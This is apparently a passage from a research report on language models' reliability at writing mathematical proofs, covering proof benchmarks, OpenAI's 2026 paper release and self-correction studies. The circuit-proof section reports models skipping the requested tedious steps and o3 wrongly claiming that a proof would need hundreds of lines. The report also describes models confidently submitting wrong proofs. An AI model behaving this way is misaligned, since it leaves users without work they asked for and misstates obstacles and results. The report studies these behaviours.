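(In their prose, Arkoudas and Batzoglou put the total for DeepSeek-R1-0528 at over 2,500, or 6.93 per proof. Their own table gives 2,284, the figure used here. The number in the prose fits another model, Hermes-4, which needed 2,770 repairs.)

Tolerating minor slips raised the score by 19 points on average across all 24 models. The gain was smallest at the two ends of the ranking, at 5 points for GPT-4o and 6 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4o's proofs usually had deeper faults that couldn't be repaired, while Opus 4.5 made few slips. DeepSeek-R1-0528 gained the most, 39 points, because it often had the right idea but wrote it down badly.

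Slips account for most of the better models' strict failures. They make up about six in seven for Gemini 2.5 Pro and a similar proportion for GPT-5.2, which has far fewer strict failures overall.

Repairs other than syntax fell from 274 for GPT-5, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou first ran in August 2025, to 8 for GPT-5.2, which they first ran in December. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, needed 646 repairs and scored 38% with the strict checker. Opus 4.5, from November, needed 41 and scored 93%. The true improvement may be larger, because the tolerant checker stops at the first serious fault and so can miss later slips in a bad proof.

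### What the tolerant checker still rejects

For each proof that still failed after repair, Arkoudas and Batzoglou classified the first error. Some proofs were unreadable. Mistral's Magistral opened a block containing only a comment that it would be filled in later. Other models invented syntax, often by nesting one proof inside another in the way most programming languages allow nesting. Some used an invented name where a formula belonged, or cited a premise that did not exist.

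Other errors were in the reasoning. Some proofs applied a rule to formulas of the wrong shape, as when Grok-4 tried to draw a conclusion from "if B then A" and "not B". Some ended with a formula other than the goal. The most clearly logical error was relying on a formula that had not been established.

GPT-5 made an error of that last kind on a problem whose goal was "A and C". A correct proof can start by assuming that A is false. Then "if B then A" makes B false, and "not C or A" makes C false. B and C therefore have the same truth value, and another premise says that C is true when they do, which is a contradiction. So A holds, and C follows easily. GPT-5 worked mostly on showing that A implies C and gave little attention to proving A, which it tried to get from "not C or A". But that premise gives A only if C is already known. In the formal proof, GPT-5 assumed "not C" and asserted A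 without justification, and both checkers would stop there.

Weaker models failed mostly on syntax, while the strongest failed mostly on logic. Opus 4.5 made no unrepairable syntax errors on the basic task. But the tally includes only the first error in each proof, so it can miss later ones. On a harder task, Arkoudas and Batzoglou read the first 30 of GPT-5's proofs that had failed on syntax and found that most also contained a logical error further down.

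### The same method over more lines

A further set of 200 problems is closer to tedious proof than the basic problems, which are short. Each describes a small circuit. The premises state that each gate, if it works, outputs the right combination of its inputs, and that the circuit should output "true" but outputs "false". The model must prove that at least one gate is broken. The method is always to suppose that all the gates work, follow the signals through, and reach a contradiction. But the median problem has 18 variables, and the proofs are roughly ten times as long as those for the basic problems.

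The gap between the two checkers is much larger here. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94% with the tolerant checker and 44% with the strict one. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and 12%, and GPT-5.1 scored 82% and 3%. No other model scored above 62%, even with the tolerant checker. Opus 4.5, the best model on the basic task, was among the weak ones here.

The slips were also far from independent. Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 5.7 repairable slips per hundred lines. If they had fallen at random, a 100-line proof would have had about a 0.3% chance of containing none, yet 44% of the model's proofs passed the strict checker. A model that misreads a rule probably does so each time the rule comes up, so some proofs are full of slips and others have none. The average slip rate is thus a poor guide to whether a particular proof will pass.

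Some models also skipped the tedious part of the proof. Half of DeepSeek-V3's 200 circuit proofs contained words such as "omit", "skip" or "brevity", as did 62 of those by OpenAI's o3 and 17 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. On another 20 problems, o3 returned no proof. Its response to one of them stated that a proof would need several hundred lines, but DeepSeek-R1 proved it in 62 lines.

Two sets of 50 problems test even longer proofs. In one, the model has to fill in the gaps in a proof. The median proof has 399 lines and 45 gaps, but most gaps need only a line or two. GPT-5.4 completed 51% of these proofs, GPT-5.2 35%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25% and Opus 4.5 none. If every gap were equally hard and the errors independent, GPT-5.4's 51% would mean it got about 1.5% of gaps wrong. This estimate is rough, because GPT-5.4 did no worse on longer proofs than on shorter ones. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suspect that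 the size of the gaps matters more than the length of the proof.

GPT-5.4 got the same score from both checkers on that set, so slips no longer mattered there. They did matter on the other set, which hides individual formulas and rule names throughout a long proof. GPT-5.4 scored 38% on it when the checker tolerated slips and 14% when it didn't. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tried a number of these problems by hand and found it fairly easy to make steady progress with patience.

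Even short proofs are hard for models in a more limited proof language. A Hilbert system has no blocks or case analysis, only three kinds of axiom and one rule, which allows q to be inferred from p and "if p then q". On 200 problems that were easier on average than the basic ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55% with strict checking and 71% with minor corrections, GPT-5.2 scored 26% and 39%, and no other model exceeded 23%. Of ten leading models, only those two proved "if A then not not A", Gemini in 9 steps and GPT-5.2 in 25.

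### Pebbles, colours and pigeons

For another 300 problems, Arkoudas and Batzoglou removed the rules. Each line gives a formula and up to five earlier ones from which it should follow, and a solver checks whether it does. They set this limit because OpenAI's models had tried to derive the goal from all the premises in one step. With no rules to misapply, models make far fewer of the slips that only the strict score penalizes, so the two scores are much closer. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 72% (67% strict), followed by GPT-5.2 with 53% and Grok-4 with 48%.

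These averages hide large differences between kinds of problem. The pebbling problems come closest to a tedious but straightforward proof. They can be pictured as a pyramid of tasks, where each task above the bottom row depends on the two below it and every task can be done in either of two ways. The premises are that every task in the bottom row gets done one way or the other and, for each combination of ways of doing the two tasks below a task, that the task above then gets done one way or the other. The goal is to prove that the top task gets done.

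The obvious proof considers two cases for each task in the bottom row. With three tasks there, it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations to follow upwards. A pyramid of height 10 has 11 tasks in its bottom row, which gives 2,048 combinations before any splits higher up.

The better proof works up one row at a time instead of following each combination to the top. It takes one task in the second row, checks the four ways of doing the two tasks beneath it, and records a lemma that the task gets done one way or the other. Later steps need only this lemma. The proof does the same for the rest of the row, then moves up. At height 10, this takes 55 lemmas with four small cases each, or 220 cases in all. The proof is still repetitive, but its length grows with the number of tasks instead of doubling with every row.

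Most of the leading models proved the pyramid problems and the simpler pebbling problems, which are long chains of "if … then" statements. But Grok-4 proved only 60% of the pyramids, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 55% of the chains.

The strongest models also did well on graph colouring. The premises of these problems amount to the claim that each point of a network has one of three colours and no two linked points share a colour, which is impossible for that network. In more than a dozen of the 70 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised what the bare letters in the premises stood for. In one, it found four points that are all linked to each other, and so need four colours, and worked through the cases from there.

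The De Bruijn problems concern an odd number of statements arranged in a ring. Because the number is odd, at least two neighbours must be both true or both false, and the proof uses this fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved all 15 problems, while GPT-5 solved 53%.

The remaining kinds of problem were harder because they depend on a count or on whether a total is odd or even. In the pigeonhole problems, each pigeon must stop at a resting place and then fly to a hole. No two pigeons may share either, but there are too few places or holes for all of them. A person would solve these by counting, but propositional logic has no numbers, so the count is spread over many small statements of the form "not both of these", none of them contradictory on its own. No model reached 40% on a related family, in which one set of formulas requires at least half of certain items and another allows at most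 half.

Unlike the circuits, these families are hard because proving them requires rediscovering a counting argument that the notation hides, which takes more insight than patience. Size alone doesn't explain the difficulty, since some of the easier families had larger problems.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also estimated the share of lines in these 300 proofs that contained a logical error, which was about 4% for GPT-5, 3.2% for Opus 4.5, 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.9% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5's error rate depends heavily on the task, since it made roughly one mistake in 10,000 steps when it only had to keep a running total. The logical errors also cluster in certain proofs. Opus 4.5 made an estimated 1,659, all in 91 proofs. Many of the models' errors were so elementary that the same model rejected the step when asked about it separately. GPT-5.2, for example, inferred "A15" from "A16 or A15".

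### Whether a slip should count as a failure

One argument for lenient grading is that the models had hardly ever seen NDL before. Even a brilliant logician would make mistakes in their first few proofs in a new notation, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare failing a sound argument for such mistakes to "nitpicking spelling errors in a love letter". Strict scores alone would also have failed to distinguish GPT-5.1, which scored 3% on the circuits, from models that had no workable approach to them.

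However, a model that can't follow a few pages of explicit rules has arguably failed at a kind of reasoning, even if every inference it intended was valid. NDL is very simple and resembles many languages the models know well. GPT-5.2 had to derive "A and B" from "B if and only if A" and B. The prompt gave a separate rule for extracting each direction of an "if and only if", with examples, and GPT-5.2 cited the wrong one. Slips and poor reasoning also tend to occur together. On the gap-filling task that all 24 models took, those that needed more repairs per line solved fewer problems (correlation −0.82).

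If a strict checker verifies the proof, a slip such as writing "B and A" for "A and B" means another attempt but can't mislead anyone. In an informal proof, a reader will usually see what was meant. A tolerant checker can ignore this slip only because the two statements mean the same thing. In the simplifier from the start of this report, swapping the two sides of a division would change the answer, so the same carelessness would be a logical error. The tolerant scores therefore show how well a model plans a proof, but they probably overstate its ability to carry one out in a subject where order matters.

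### Later models

Arkoudas and Batzoglou ran no model newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the writing tasks. Later results are available for a different test, Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), which asks for Lean proofs of graduate-level mathematics. According to Epoch AI, a problem counts as solved only if Lean's checker accepts the proof, with no partial credit. By 29 October 2026, four models had scored 100%, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

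These scores come from the strictest kind of checker, so at least on problems of this size, slips no longer stop the best models from finishing. But the conditions are much easier than ProofGrid's. The models have seen a lot of Lean in training, and they can run drafts through it and read the error messages before submitting. Sonnet 5.5 used about 420,000 tokens and nearly six minutes per problem, presumably in part on drafts that Lean rejected.

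## Which errors remain in proofs written in ordinary mathematical language

Mathematicians still write most of their proofs informally, and language models do the same unless someone asks for code. If such a proof is wrong, a person has to find the suspect step, decide whether it is a mistake, and judge how much it matters.

Informal proofs also have no natural unit for counting errors. Arkoudas and Batzoglou could estimate error rates per line because each line in their test held a single inference, but a sentence of ordinary mathematics may hold one inference or dozens. If a proof ends with "the other 40 cases are similar" and one of those cases is false, a reader could record one bad step in forty, one bad sentence or one failed proof. Researchers who study informal proofs usually pass or fail each proof as a whole, and so have no per-step error rate to put into the compounding formula.

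Gaps such as "the same argument" in the simplifier proof also make it harder to judge whether a proof is correct. A textbook might prove by induction that the first n odd numbers add up to n² and call the inductive step immediate, which it is, because n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². Another proof might use the same word for a step that is false. A gap is minor if a competent reader could fill it without a new idea, but the only sure way to find out is to fill it, and hardly anyone fills every gap in a long proof.

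### Four common mistakes and some rarer ones

In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) sorted models' mistakes by kind. Their dataset, RFMDataset, has 200 problems, with 52 at middle-school level, 88 at high-school level and 60 at undergraduate level. Ten reasoning models each attempted every problem once. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the proofs and assigned each failed one to one or more of ten kinds of mistake, with an extra category for anything else.

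The same four kinds dominated for every model and at every level of difficulty. The plainest is a step that breaks a rule of logic or algebra. One example in the study goes from a < b and c < d to a − c < b − d. With a = 1, b = 2, c = 1 and d = 5, that would make 0 less than −3. (Guo and colleagues remark that the inference is false when c and d are negative, but as these numbers show, it can also fail when all four are positive.)

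Another common mistake is a hidden assumption, where the writer uses a theorem without checking its conditions. The study's example is swapping a limit and an integral without first proving uniform convergence, which means roughly that the functions approach their limit at the same pace everywhere. Suppose the nth function is n between 0 and 1/n and 0 everywhere else. The area under each function is 1. But at any fixed point the values are 0 from some n onwards, so the limit is 0 everywhere and the area under it is 0, not 1. A writer who omits the condition is in effect citing a stronger theorem, which is false. The faulty e × 0 line in the simplifier proof is also a mistake of this kind.

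Vague arguments rely on intuition or on the word "obviously", as in "the series obviously converges because the terms get smaller". The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … get smaller, yet the sum grows without limit, because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, as is the sum of the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. Incomplete proofs leave out a whole part. A model may prove only one direction of an "if and only if", or state the induction hypothesis but never show that the claim for k implies the claim for k + 1.

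Rarer errors include missing cases. A proof might divide functions into always positive, always zero and always negative, and so overlook every function that changes sign. Guo and colleagues also count overlapping cases as a mistake, although covering some objects twice does no harm to a proof by cases. Some proofs are circular, meaning they assume what they set out to show. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro made this error on one of the problems. In other proofs, models checked n = 1, 3 and 5 and concluded that a claim was true for all n, or ignored an endpoint where the argument fails.

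Missing cases and neglected endpoints may well be the typical mistakes in tedious proofs, but the RFMDataset is poorly suited to checking this. Guo and colleagues wanted to test deeper reasoning, so they excluded problems whose solution plan a solver could derive "intuitively and deterministically", which removes nearly all tedious but straightforward proofs.

### Mid-2025 scores

The table gives the share of problems that the judge passed, for six of the ten models.

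| Model | Middle school | High school | Undergraduate | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June preview) | 50% | 60% | 67% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May preview) | 52% | 53% | 73% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 27% | 42% | 38% | 37% |
| OpenAI o3 | 31% | 30% | 38% | 32.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 19% | 14% | 12% | 14.5% |
| OpenAI o1 | 8% | 15% | 18% | 14% |

Eight of the ten models did better on undergraduate problems than on middle-school ones. The subject probably matters more than the school level. The models were weakest in geometry, number sequences, combinatorics and probability, and stronger in algebra and number theory. Difficulty within a level also mattered, but even on the easiest problems only the two Gemini models scored above 60%.

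The scores probably understate how many proofs were sound. Guo and colleagues had people mark a sample of the answers, and the human verdicts mostly agreed with those of the judge, Gemini. Where they differed, Gemini tended to be stricter. It marked a proof incomplete if the proof correctly used an unfamiliar theorem without proving it, so some of the "incomplete proofs" in the study have gaps that a working mathematician would have allowed. Gemini was also one of the ten models tested, so its 59% score is based on its own marking.

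All ten models are now several generations old. In First Proof, a test from 2026, mathematicians judged proofs of much harder problems.

### First Proof

Eleven research mathematicians set up First Proof to see whether AI could write the kind of proofs that come up in their own work. It consists of lemmas, the smaller technical results that a mathematician needs on the way to a bigger theorem, rather than contest problems, which have neat answers and a known style. The first ten lemmas came from fields such as algebraic topology, spectral graph theory and numerical linear algebra. The organisers had proved all of them but published none of the proofs, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. They encrypted their solutions, gave participants a week and released the solutions on 13 February 2026.

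Before the public round, the team tried the problems on models including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, and experts judged two of them correct. A mathematician with no other information about one of these proofs should therefore have given it about a one-in-five chance of being right.

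OpenAI did better with an unreleased model, though under looser conditions. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called the attempt a one-week side project and admitted that the method left a lot to be desired. Mathematicians worked alongside the model, although the rules barred people from contributing mathematical ideas. Pachocki said six solutions, to problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had a high chance of being correct, but another version of OpenAI's claim leaves out problem 2. Outside mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six.

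Scientific American reported that experts were questioning a number of other credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the organisers released the answers, and that proper vetting would take days. Judging originality was harder still. "Nothing in math is totally without precedent," said Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not on the team. That difficulty matters little for a routine lemma, since its user wants a correct proof and an old method will do.

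The second round, a few months later, had stricter rules. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes ten new problems from a wider range of fields. The organisers insisted on testing publicly available models, and only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the conditions. This time the organisers paid expert graders, who met at Harvard and completed in two days a review that normally takes a journal half a year or more.

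The graders counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and a mathematician could probably patch them easily. Journals apply much the same standard when they accept a paper "with minor revisions". Some proofs fell right on the line, which is why the published scores are ranges:

- GPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten.
- IMProofBench, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven. It has the same ChatGPT model at its core but can consult other companies' models when it gets stuck.
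- Six or seven problems had a basically correct answer from at least one system.

The last two figures are the same, so the other three systems together can have solved at most one problem that IMProofBench missed. That leaves three or four problems that no system solved, and a vote among the systems would not have helped on those.

Ten problems are too few to rank systems precisely. A system with an even chance on every problem would score from three to seven about 89% of the time, so the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and IMProofBench could be luck. The scores also count only correct proofs, so they do not distinguish a system that admitted it could not solve the rest from one that confidently submitted wrong proofs. That difference is large for a user. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on the team, said that in some cases the systems ran up almost $1,000 in charges to reach a wrong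 answer.

Still, the comparison with 2025 is encouraging. The best models of mid-2025 proved about 59% of a set of school and undergraduate problems, according to a rather strict judge. About a year later, a public model could prove nearly half of a set of unpublished research lemmas by journal standards.

In one of the second-round proofs, the AI carried out a tedious strategy. Abouzaid said that the problem's authors had thought of the same strategy but found it too tedious to pursue.

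### A mistake inside a calculation

Mistakes are also hardest to see in long calculations like that one. A reader who checks a proof usually checks its plan first, including where each lemma comes from, whether the cases are exhaustive, and whether the cited theorem applies. The plan can be sound even if a calculation in the middle is wrong. Suppose a proof claims that two long expressions cancel, so that X − X = 0. If a sign error was made in deriving the second expression, the correct total is 2X, but the surrounding text reads the same. To notice the error, the reader has to redo the calculation they hoped to leave to the model.

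Vague steps in a proof are easy to spot, because a word like "obviously" shows the grader where to check. When a model writes out every line of a long derivation, the grader has no such hint and may check the proof less carefully than necessary. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

A sign error of this sort led to the best-known corrections of 2026.

### The October 2026 papers

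On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers to a public GitHub repository. An internal model had written the papers, which are on 372 open problems in fields from algebra and geometry to computer science. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI mentions rules for revising and citing the papers and promises better exposition in future releases.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the figures four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Most of the results are general proofs, and 78 are counterexamples. On average, a result took about as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use.

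About 42% of the results, some 156, are proved, since they came with a complete proof in Lean. But a Lean proof does not show that the written proof in the accompanying paper is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* recounts that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier had a Lean proof that does not match its written one. The other 216 or so results had only informal proofs, at least at the time of release, and OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors.

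The first errors came to light within a day of OpenAI releasing 722 manuscripts. On 7 October it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on a construction that failed as a result. One of the three concerns Weil classes, a topic in algebraic geometry, on certain eight-dimensional spaces. Its repository name includes the date 18 September, so the error had probably been there for more than two weeks before the withdrawal.

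OpenAI revised another fourteen manuscripts at the same time. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the changes as repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and one updated citation.

Of the 722 papers, three were withdrawn (0.4%) and fourteen revised (1.9%). The withdrawn papers contained logical errors that OpenAI could not repair, at least not quickly. The revisions vary in seriousness. An outdated citation is not a mathematical mistake, but a missing hypothesis may be a slip in writing or may mean that the theorem was false as stated. Some of the corrected papers were also seriously wrong, since Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, from The Conversation, that OpenAI corrected some for flaws that had invalidated their conclusions. Leech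 and colleagues fairly point out that repairs like these are normal in research mathematics, and a journal referee would probably have asked for many of them.

The manuscripts also depend on one another, and the three failures come from a single mistake. A paper that builds on a lemma inherits its errors, and when a model writes hundreds of papers in a few weeks, some of them will build on others that no person has read.

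### Why the true number is higher

People found reason to change seventeen of the 722 papers in the first day or so, but nobody could have read them all in that time. Most mathematicians can judge only the few in their own field, and the guide to the release, a list of summaries, is about 40 pages long. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts close to his speciality. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

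Many of the papers are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician tells of a senior colleague who tried to read the paper solving one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, was less critical of the papers he looked at and thought they cited other people's work better than before. Readers who give up on a paper don't report its errors, so the least readable papers will tend to have the fewest reported errors.

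Accounts differ on who caught the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. The manuscripts that passed deserve more trust if OpenAI checked all of them systematically, but the rest are about as doubtful as before if an expert just happened to check the one with the error.

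If the sign error is counted as a single fatal mistake among the 216 or so results without a Lean proof, it sets only a minimum on the error rate unless we know how much careful reading has taken place. If 10% of those results were wrong, there would be about 22 bad ones, and readers would expect to find one after carefully checking a twentieth of the results. If only 1% were wrong, there would be about two, and readers would expect to find one after checking half.

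Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that he suspects readers will find more errors, and he thinks OpenAI should have first announced the papers that have Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the proofs that Lean has not checked, which are the majority. As late as 29 November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals, the figure from the first day.

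The release also doesn't show how often the model is wrong before anyone filters its output, and a mathematician who asks a model for a routine lemma gets unfiltered output. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published work on 372. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures as well. In some of the missing attempts, the model may have given up, which would only waste a user's time. Others may have ended in finished proofs that were wrong, as eight of the ten were in the first trial of First Proof, and OpenAI may have caught the errors in its own checks.

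## Whether models find and fix their own mistakes

A wrong proof does little harm if the model that wrote it corrects the mistake before anyone relies on it. The model has to detect that something is wrong, find the bad step and replace it with a correct one, and it can succeed at one of these and fail at the next. A model that rereads the simplifier proof might detect a problem with division but attribute it to the e ÷ f line, which is sound. Or it might find the right line, e × 0, but try to fix it by adding "unless x is 0", which handles 1 ÷ x but not 1 ÷ y.

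Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured noticing and repairing separately, using 500 school word problems and models that were already old. GPT-3.5 got 168 problems wrong. When Li asked whether each of these solutions contained an error, it answered yes for 137, but it repaired only 45 when Li told it to check its steps. Claude 3 Haiku saw an error in just 15 of its 148 wrong solutions and still repaired 43. So a model can repair an answer without noticing the mistake, presumably because it solves the problem afresh and sometimes ends up somewhere better. (The 137 flatters GPT-3.5 a little. Li asked only about wrong solutions, so a model that condemned everything would have scored 100%.)

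Finding the first mistake matters most in a long proof, because later steps may rest on it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had eight open models write solutions as separate steps. If a solution was wrong, the model had to name the first bad step, and the system deleted the text from that step onward and let the model continue. If the model named a step that came too late, the real mistake stayed in the text it continued from. The models found the first mistake more reliably in separate steps than in running text, and the advantage grew with model size.

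When an outside check identified the wrong solutions, this method gained 20–40% over ordinary step-by-step answers. It still produced a net gain when the models judged their own solutions, but Samanta and colleagues found that existing self-correction methods could break more answers than they fixed.

### Asking for a second look

A model may correct itself partway through an answer, or only after it has finished and someone asks it to look again. At first, researchers paid more attention to the second case. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested a routine in which models solved a problem, criticised their answer and revised it. According to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the models could not reliably correct their reasoning, and often did worse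 after the review, unless the request to criticise contained helpful information.

Experimenters can easily supply such information by accident. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right. When it reviews all its answers, it fixes 5 of the 20 wrong ones and spoils 6 of the 80 right ones, so its score drops to 79. If the experimenters use the answer key to request a review of only the 20 wrong answers, its score rises to 85 instead. The 6-point difference comes from knowing which answers are wrong, which is external feedback.

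*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4o missed its own mistake when asked to check its work. The problem was a very tedious one about boxes nested inside other boxes, each with its own weight. GPT-4o began by giving the weight of box L as 2 pounds. The correct weight is 10 pounds, because box L contains box K, which contains an 8-pound box R. The mistake led to a total of 80 pounds instead of 120. When the user said the answer was wrong, GPT-4o worked the problem again and got 120. But when the user asked it to check its first line against the problem sentence by sentence, it wrote that box L contains box K and then confirmed that 2 pounds was correct.

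In late 2024, companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. In its simplest form, this training rewards any line of reasoning that ends in the right answer, without showing the model how to check its work. Silver and colleagues point out that DeepSeek got self-checking behaviour this way from a model that had been trained only to predict text. Models trained like this often write "Wait" or "Hold on" partway through and recheck their earlier steps.

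### Mistakes planted partway through an answer

In June 2025 Silver and colleagues tested whether models can recover from an error without stopping to review. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then inserted a mistake, for example by changing 1.5 to 15 or swapping multiplication for division, and the first model continued as if it had written all of the text. In a variant, a different model wrote the beginning. The table gives the share of school word problems with a correct final answer for six of the models.

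| Model | No planted error | Error in its own beginning | Error in another model's beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 89% | 87% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95% | 66% | 24% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 96% | 43% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95% | 42% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 91% | 12% | 16% |
| Nemo 12B | 88% | 9% | 9% |

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 performed almost as well as before, but QwQ, the other reasoning model, did badly when it had to continue text in an unfamiliar style, so its checking seems to depend on the style of the preceding text. LLaMA and Qwen, which had no special training in long reasoning, still recovered from mistakes about four times in ten. Silver and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies strong models' existing ability to correct mistakes.

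They also admit that the test may be too easy. A model that would have written 1.5 assigns a low probability to 15, and that may be enough to make it recheck. Its own mistakes mostly lack this cue because they are, almost by definition, outputs to which it assigned a high probability.

### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to see it, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, July 2025) tests for the difference by putting the same error either in the model's own answer, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, which the model replies to. Everything else stays the same. For example, if the model has already answered 3 to 1 + 1, it may stop there, but if the user writes that the answer is 3, the same model explains that it is 2.

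The measure is the share of the model's ability to correct that disappears when the error is its own:

```
blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own answer
                  / accuracy with the error in the user's message)
```

If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is the user's and 15% of the time when the error is its own, the blind spot is 75%.

Tsui tested models on 286 trivial problems with an obviously wrong answer, 1,313 school word problems with an error that GPT-4.1 had inserted into the working, and 448 harder problems with errors that a language model had actually made. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was 62.8% on problems outside mathematics, such as keeping track of objects. Few commercial models accept an answer begun by the user, but Tsui tested two from Anthropic that do, and the blind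 spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Reasoning models had a blind spot near zero, and sometimes slightly below it, but a small blind spot doesn't mean that a model corrects most errors. An 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, had a blind spot of about half a percent on the hardest set, yet it reached the right answer on only 49% of the problems, wherever the error appeared.

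### What "Wait" does

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own answer, which shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models on answers with a planted error, alongside that of a reasoning model from the same family.

| Model | As it is | With "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart |
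|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

The word contains no mathematics, so the models must already have been able to fix most of these errors. Tsui traces the problem to the text used to teach models to answer questions. In five common collections of such text, the median example contained no word like "wait" or "however" that marks a change of mind. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. People polish the example answers they write, so those answers rarely show someone making a mistake and then correcting it.

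However, every answer in the benchmark contains an error, so adding "Wait" is always appropriate there. A user with an unchecked proof doesn't know where to add it, and the benchmark does not measure how many correct steps a model would abandon after reading "Wait". Adding the word only where there is a mistake would again be external feedback.

Tsui also examined the internal activity of two small models. The activity differed consistently depending on whether an error was in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and shifting it towards the pattern for errors in the user's message made the models correct more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" hardly changed the activity in that direction, so it seems to work by a different mechanism.

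### Teaching with corrected mistakes

If polished training text causes the blind spot, training on text that includes corrections should reduce it. Tsui lightly fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and the blind spot fell by 76%. The improvement appeared on mathematical problems even though more than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model had probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new facts.

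Ye and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial school problems. Some models saw only correct solutions, and others saw solutions in which each wrong step came just before its correction. The second group solved more problems, even when errors preceded about half of the steps in their training text. These models still wrote mostly correct steps and corrected their rare mistakes.

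Even the models trained only on correct solutions could detect their own wrong steps more than 99% of the time after a very small adjustment. Fixing those steps was harder. Light extra training on corrections, of the kind that worked for Tsui, did not significantly improve accuracy, but thorough retraining did. The two findings may be compatible. Tsui's model had learned from ordinary text, in which people sometimes correct themselves, so it may have needed only a little extra training. Tsui also measured recovery from planted errors, whereas Ye and colleagues counted how many problems were solved correctly from start to finish.

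Later work has tried both keeping mistakes in the training text and removing them. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes training in which every step is an ordinary step, a signal that the previous step was wrong, or a corrected version of the wrong step. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues remove the mistakes. A second model with access to a reference solution cuts a stalled attempt back to its last useful paragraph and inserts a hint. Training on this text raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on olympiad proofs from 0.97 to 1.15 out of 7, but at either score nearly all of the proofs are wrong.

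### The mistakes models make on their own

Tests with planted errors measure what a model can do under favourable conditions, and Tsui says that 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. To estimate that rate, Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these. The models had the knowledge to catch those errors but had originally missed them. The remaining errors are ambiguous, since the models may have lacked the knowledge to catch them or may have again failed to use it.

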